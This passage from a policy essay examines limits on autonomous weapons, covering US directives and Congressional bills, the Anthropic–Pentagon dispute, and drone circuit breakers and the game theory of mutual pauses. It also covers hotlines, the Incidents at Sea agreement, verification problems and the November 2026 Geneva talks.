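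The main objection is to the haste. In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Gallego (2026) adds that the United States might lose its bases in an allied country after such an accident, and that enemies therefore have a reason to cause one by deceiving a badly tested weapon. He gives no example, but the motive is plausible, and it is a reason to test thresholds against an opponent who is trying to trigger them.

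A Pentagon official responded to such worries by telling NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". But the directive doesn't require a human in the loop. It defines weapons that choose their own targets and sets out how to get them approved. If officials believe the description given to NOTUS, they may be relying on a safeguard that the rules don't contain.

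### Who gets to set the limits

Congress has been writing its own rules into the 2027 defence bill. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the version that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. It would put the directive's senior review into law. It would also require that operators can supervise and stop a weapon, that the weapon records how it selected its targets, and that the Pentagon collects reports of failures and near misses. The bill would prohibit AI systems from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill would keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well.

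The committee still told the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and its text doesn't define human judgment more precisely than the directive does. The office that would have to test the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, but it goes further than the directive in one respect. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that it calls for guidelines on software that recommends targets or influences the decision to use force. POGO, a group that monitors government spending, says the bill is almost done.

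None of these proposals would require a running total or name the actions that need a political decision. The near-miss reports might matter most in the long run, because setting a sensible limit for a weapon requires knowing how often it goes wrong.

Anthropic also tried to set a limit. Its contract terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. The June memorandum now requires that no supplier be able to switch off or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on. Nguyen and Horowitz point out that this settles who controls a system once it is in service, but not whether the company, the president, the courts or Congress should decide what the system may do.

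A supplier's veto is a poor substitute for political control, because no voter chose the supplier and its terms can change with its management. But if the executive alone sets the limits, it can also change them alone, perhaps under pressure, and the defence committees may not hear about a change to the directive until a month later. Nguyen wants Congress to write the limits into law. Because statutes are slow to change, they are better suited to a rule about who must approve an attack on another country's coast than to a number such as 40 shots a day.

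## Could automatic pauses work between enemies?

A government can limit its own weapons on its own, but if only one side stops shooting, the other may take advantage. This makes a circuit breaker harder to design than an escalation threshold. A threshold holds back one kind of action, whereas a circuit breaker slows or stops a whole force, even if the rules permitted every shot so far. No one can halt two opposing navies the way a stock exchange halts all its traders. A pause must therefore be worth making even if the enemy keeps fighting, or each side must have reason to expect the other to pause too.

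### What a breaker could measure and do

The table gives four possible triggers for the drones that patrol ahead of the tankers. All the limits are invented.

| What the breaker measures | Limit | What the drones do at the limit | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of fire | 15 shots by all the drones in any minute | Stop attacking for 60 seconds but keep defending | Decoys drive up the count |
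| Losses | Three drones lost in five minutes | Return to the frigate | The enemy learns how many it needs to shoot down |
| Spread | First shot in a new area | Hand over to an officer | The officer has too little time to understand the situation |
| Disagreement between sensors | Radar and cameras differ by more than three boats | Slow down and look again | Fog or jamming keeps setting it off |

In the earlier example with a growth factor of 1.1 and ten-second rounds, drones that began with one shot would fire about 8 in the first minute, 14 in the second and 24 in the third. The limit on the rate of fire would stop them a little after two minutes.

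A breaker could also directly measure growth in the rate of fire. A force that fires 20 shots every minute is fighting hard but not escalating, whereas one that goes from 8 shots a minute to 14 is escalating. The drones could pause whenever the number of shots rose by half from one minute to the next. The rule would also need a minimum count, because going from two shots to four doubles the rate but may mean nothing.

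Holding offensive fire while continuing to defend seems the best response, because the frigate can still shoot down whatever is coming at it. But attack and defence overlap. A drone that sinks a boat closing on a tanker is defending the tanker, and the best defence against a missile launcher may be to destroy it. The software would need a cruder rule, such as letting the drones fire during a pause only at missiles and drones in flight, or at boats within 2 kilometres of a ship.

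Sending the drones back gives up the patrol box, but it puts distance between the two forces, which lengthens each round. The neighbour can also easily see the withdrawal.

Handing control to a person is risky unless the machine first gives that person time to react. In June 2009 the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 switched itself off over the Atlantic after ice blocked the speed sensors and their readings stopped agreeing. The aircraft could still fly, but the startled pilots stalled it, and it hit the sea less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people aboard. An officer who suddenly receives control of eight drones during an exchange of fire would be in a similar position, so the drones should stop attacking before they hand over control.

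### Pausing alone and pausing together

One side can build a pause into its own forces without the enemy's agreement. The pause ends an exchange of fire if the enemy's drones fire only in reply, but not if the enemy has decided to attack.

A pause can therefore help an officer tell which of these is happening. If the enemy stops launching within seconds of his own side's pause, each side's program was probably reacting to the other's launches. He has to watch launches rather than hits, because drones that took off 5 kilometres away before the pause will keep arriving for about three minutes. He could still be wrong, because the enemy may have stopped to reload.

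A pause protects each side better if both observe it. It could be based on a written agreement or only on a shared expectation, like the unspoken "no gas" rule of the Second World War. But the two breakers would rarely trip at the same moment. The frigate's drones might reach their limit of 15 shots when the neighbour's had fired only 12, and would then pause alone. Both sides could program their drones to stop attacking when they see the other side stop, so that only one breaker has to trip.

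### Jamming, false alarms and tricks

Jamming prevents the drones from keeping a shared count of shots. Each drone then knows only its own, so some will pause while others keep attacking, and the neighbour may not recognise this as a pause. A schedule would avoid this problem and require only a clock. For example, every drone could stop attacking for the last 20 seconds of every other minute. The neighbour would soon learn the pattern, and might then pause at the same times or choose those times to attack.

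A breaker that checks its sensors every ten seconds makes 8,640 checks a day. If one check in a thousand gives a false alarm, the breaker will pause the drones for no reason nearly nine times a day, and the crew will soon want to switch it off. If it trips only when two independent sensors both detect a problem, each with the same error rate, a false pause should happen about once every four months. But fog, jamming or a bad software update can affect both sensors at once, which would make false pauses more frequent.

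An enemy can also use up the 15 shots with decoys, as it could with the daily limit, and then send its boats during the 60-second pause this triggers. Continued defence reduces the harm. The navy could also let an officer decide after the second pause in an hour, or program the pause to end early if an attack begins.

The last option could fail in exactly the case the breaker was meant for. If the drones started fighting because they mistook sunlight for a rocket, the same mistake could also end the pause. A pause that no sensor reading can end reduces the risk from such errors but increases the risk from a real attack. A compromise would let the drones resume fighting only after a ship has actually been hit, but somebody would have to accept that hit.

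### When does pausing pay?

A simple game from economics shows what each side has to believe before a pause makes sense. The numbers, which are only illustrative, show how good each outcome is for the frigate's government. The neighbour faces the same choices in reverse.

| | Neighbour pauses | Neighbour continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Frigate pauses** | 3 | 0 |
| **Frigate continues** | 4 or 2 | 1 |

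Both governments prefer a joint pause, worth 3, to continued fighting, worth 1. The result depends on how much a government gains by continuing to fight while its neighbour pauses. Let *p* be the chance that the neighbour pauses.

If continuing alone earns 4, then pausing is worth 3*p* on average. Continuing is worth

4p + (1 − p) = 3p + 1

Each side's payoff is exactly 1 higher if it continues than if it pauses, however likely its neighbour is to pause. Both sides therefore continue and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

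If continuing alone earns only 2, pausing is better when

3p > 2p + (1 − p)

which means that *p* must be above 50%. Each side now wants to do whatever the other does, and the obstacle is doubt about the other side.

Active defences protect a side that pauses alone. If they raise its payoff from 0 to 0.75, pausing is better when

3p + 0.75(1 − p) > 2p + (1 − p)

and *p* has to be only above 20%. Defences don't help in the same way if continuing alone still earns 4. Pausing then loses at every value of *p*, even with the payoff of 0.75.

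A government that wants pauses to work should therefore begin with what an enemy could gain by ignoring one. Good defences and spread-out ships both reduce that gain. Short pauses may help most. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling suggested that two parties who don't trust each other can divide a large bargain into small ones, so that neither ever risks much. If a ten-second pause renews only while the other side also holds back, the frigate is exposed to ten seconds of unanswered attack. It might lose the battle during a ten-minute pause.

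Talking can also help in the game if continuing alone earns 2, because a credible promise can raise *p* from 40% to 60% and change the decision. If continuing alone earns 4, each side would break its promise if the game lasts a single round. Real fights can last many rounds, and the prospect of retaliation makes promises more valuable than they are in the game. Chupilkin's AI models likewise fought less often when they could exchange messages.

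To raise *p*, the neighbour needs machines that detect when the limit has been reached, as well as good intentions. If there is an 80% chance that the neighbour has installed a breaker and a 60% chance that an installed breaker would trip in time, *p* is 48%, which is slightly too low in the second case.

In practice, the two sides would seldom have the same payoffs. The side that is winning loses more by stopping, and a government that wants to overthrow its enemy may not value a joint pause at all. Automatic pauses suit limited fights that neither government wanted to escalate.

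### A line between capitals

A pause gives leaders some time, but they also need a way to communicate with each other. During the Cuban crisis of 1962, Khrushchev's long letter of 26 October took about 12 hours to reach Kennedy in full. Two days later, to save time, Moscow announced by radio that it would withdraw the missiles. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, which opened that August. It used teleprinters, not the red telephone of legend. Each side wrote in its own language, which gave the other time to translate carefully.

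The line proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, a US carrier sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow what the aircraft were doing before anyone there could mistake them for an attack on Egypt. Two governments would need to explain their actions in the same way after a clash between drones.

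No hotline could have kept up with the clash, because people must write, translate and read each message. A hotline becomes useful only once the shooting has slowed.

An automatic pause also needs somebody on the other side who will answer and who knows the truth. In February 2018, American officers in Syria asked the Russian command over a direct line about a force approaching their allies. The Russians said it wasn't theirs. American aircraft attacked it and killed an unknown number of Russian mercenaries. In March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. Pakistan complained that India had given no immediate warning, and India publicly admitted the accident only two days later. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

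Some enemies won't have a hotline. When American officials suggested a naval hotline with Iran in 2011, a commander in the Revolutionary Guards replied that Iran would set one up when its own ships were in the Gulf of Mexico.

### Rules for ships that meet at sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely, aimed their guns at each other and sometimes collided. The destroyer *Walker* scraped Soviet ships on two successive days in May 1967, and a year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American carrier. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement. It required ships to keep clear of each other's formations and signal their manoeuvres, and it banned simulated attacks, such as pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. The two navies agreed to exchange information about incidents and to meet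 every year to review them.

The American political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement "a quiet success" in a 1985 study, and incidents do seem to have become rarer and less serious. In October 1973, during another Arab–Israeli war, the two navies had about 150 ships in the Mediterranean and avoided a major collision, although Soviet ships practised attacks on the American carriers. It is hard to say how much credit the agreement deserves, because relations had improved by 1972 and the Soviet Union had acquired a large ocean-going fleet that it didn't want to lose in accidents.

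The agreement worked less well against deliberate provocation. In February 1988 two Soviet warships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea to protest their passage through waters that Moscow claimed. In April 2016 Russian aircraft made mock attack runs on the destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic and came within about 10 metres of it. In both cases the crews could see what the other side was doing, and nobody fired.

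Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar arrangement for machines in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for CNAS. Their "international autonomous incidents agreement" would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave around each other. They hoped it would reduce accidental escalation and make it clearer whether a machine's behaviour reflected its government's intentions.

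The 1972 agreement could leave much to captains' judgement. Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances, but the Americans refused, and the final text required ships to stay well clear without specifying a distance. Captains understood this well enough, but drones would need an exact figure. An agreement might bar drones from coming within 500 metres of a foreign warship and require them to stop attacking within ten seconds of seeing an agreed light signal. Negotiators would have to settle details that were once left to sailors, and each side's lawyers would look for loopholes its rival might exploit.

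The older agreement also applied to navies at peace. Its rule against aiming guns would do little once ships were firing at each other. The frigate and its neighbour would have to agree on their rules before the first clash, while both still wanted to avoid one. In Hormuz, where the shooting began in February, a short local arrangement to let certain convoys pass might be the most anyone could get.

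### Checking software that nobody can see

Inspectors could count missiles because missiles are large and hard to hide. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory before it expired in February 2026. An inspector who wanted to confirm that a drone pauses after 15 shots would have to read its software, and the owner could replace that software as soon as she left. Few navies would let her read it anyway, since an enemy who had read the code would know how to trigger a pause. Even checking for a human operator is difficult, because a drone that waits for an officer's approval may look the same from outside as one that doesn't.

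Behaviour is easier to observe. The neighbour can see how close the drones come and whether they fire first. It can also time their replies. A reply within a fifth of a second didn't come from a person, but a slower one doesn't prove that a person was involved, since software can wait. Two navies could also demonstrate their breakers in an exercise, with each watching the other's drones stop on a signal, though this wouldn't prove that the drones would stop in a war.

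In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a way to check after an attack whether a person had made the decisions. A state would keep a detailed record of each attack and give an international body a digital fingerprint of it, which is a short code calculated from the whole record that would change if anything in the record changed. The state could keep each record secret until an inspector asked for it, and the inspector could then use the code to confirm that nobody had altered it. However, the method can't prove that the state recorded the attack honestly, and the process takes months.

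Pauses are easier to verify than most arms control measures because each side can see whether the other has stopped shooting. Neither side has to trust the other's declarations about its software for long, provided it can see whether the shooting has stopped before it has lost too much.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The closest thing to an agreement between rivals on this subject covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over that decision. It was the first time the two countries had said so together. Their statement didn't define its terms or provide a way to check compliance.

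Little has come of the principle. Kimball wrote in September 2026 that nuclear states had held no sustained discussions on how each would put it into practice, and he urged Trump and Xi to begin talks at their Washington summit that month. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command. More than 110 states voted for it, and the United States and Russia were among the few that voted against.

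The principle also permits a lot. The Soviet Perimeter system arguably complied with it, since officers would have made the final choice. A president who has five minutes to act on an AI system's summary of the warning data also complies. Kimball considers the pledge necessary but, for reasons like these, insufficient. He wants nuclear states to report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and to give up plans for prompt retaliation. He also proposes technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" in command systems, which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear use. These firebreaks resemble a circuit breaker that rivals agree on, but he doesn't say what they would measure or how one side could confirm that the other had installed them.

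### Geneva, November 2026

Most diplomacy on automated weapons has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. An expert group finished three years of work on autonomous weapons in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the convention's 128 members, a majority. By November, support had risen to about 100 states, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

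A majority isn't enough, because the convention works by consensus. Before a five-day conference that opened on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. The United States then suggested five more years of talks about optional guidelines, according to press reports cited in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Two EU diplomats said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules.

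*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes a draft from the last night of talks, at about 2 a.m. on the Saturday, that would have had states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected the word "negotiate" and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 the text used "elaborate" instead, and the phrase was gone. States accepted this version and gave themselves until 2028.

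Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, calls the result a setback. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Both descriptions are partly right. The earlier mandate only allowed the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in United Nations, 2025), and states have now agreed to draft the instrument itself. But they haven't agreed that it will be binding, and any one of them can still block it.

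### The case for a treaty and the case against

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has made the most detailed case for binding rules. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that it is hard to imagine a realistic battle in which machines could target people without a serious risk of breaking the law, since they might kill soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC also expects such weapons to spread to police forces and armed groups. Other supporters of binding rules argue that because the laws of war place duties on states and people, it may be unclear who answers for a machine's mistake.

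Russia and the United States reply that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey told the expert group that references to human control created no new legal standard and shouldn't require constant direct control of a weapon. Turkey's objection to constant control has some merit, because nobody can directly control an interceptor that has to fire within seconds.

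Military advantage probably matters at least as much as the legal arguments. Creutz (2026) writes in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, that it appears to be paramount. *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (The Conversation, 2026) gives the reason in its title. In the pause game, this is the fear of ending up with a payoff of 0. Better arguments about humanitarian law won't remove that fear, although good defences or a rival's visible restraint might reduce it.

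Support for voluntary rules has weakened too. More than 60 countries signed the text of a 2024 summit in Seoul on responsible military AI, but only 35 of 85 signed the next summit's text, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* from CIGI, a Canadian think tank. CIGI predicts that without shared limits an escalatory spiral "will likely soon follow". The decline in signatures is weak evidence for that prediction.

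Løvold thinks that states serious about a treaty will now have to pursue it outside the convention. Campaigners did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties. Such a treaty can still save lives by making a weapon disreputable, but it would do little for a pause between enemies if either of them stayed out. Like the Incidents at Sea agreement, a pause needs the consent of only the two governments that might fight, so they could agree to one without waiting for the talks in Geneva.

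### Speed and escalation in the texts

Resolution 80/57 of the UN General Assembly lists miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts among its concerns about autonomous weapons. The Geneva drafts come closest to practical limits. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December working draft, would have states restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and "the number of engagements" that a weapon can carry out by itself. A cap on engagements is close to the running total of shots in the table for the strait. The draft also says that people should be able to deactivate weapons "in a timely manner", but it accepts a self-destruct mechanism as an alternative, so a drone that destroys itself after six hours would comply even if nobody could stop it in the first five minutes.

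The draft contains nothing about how fast two opposing systems may react to each other, or about pausing when fighting escalates. The experts' final report in September did more to remove safeguards than to add them. Human Rights Watch says the report dropped references to predictability and reliability, which would matter to anyone trying to guess how an enemy's machines will respond.

This gap follows from the law the talks are based on. Humanitarian law requires each attack to have a lawful target and avoid excessive harm to civilians. Every shot between two fleets of drones could meet those requirements while the fighting escalated.

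The two concerns can even conflict. To protect civilians, the ICRC wants autonomous weapons limited to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as warships and military radars. The table for the strait reserves decisions on those same targets for ministers. The ICRC's kind of rule would protect the crew of a fishing dhow from the frigate's drones but still allow the drones to destroy a warning radar.
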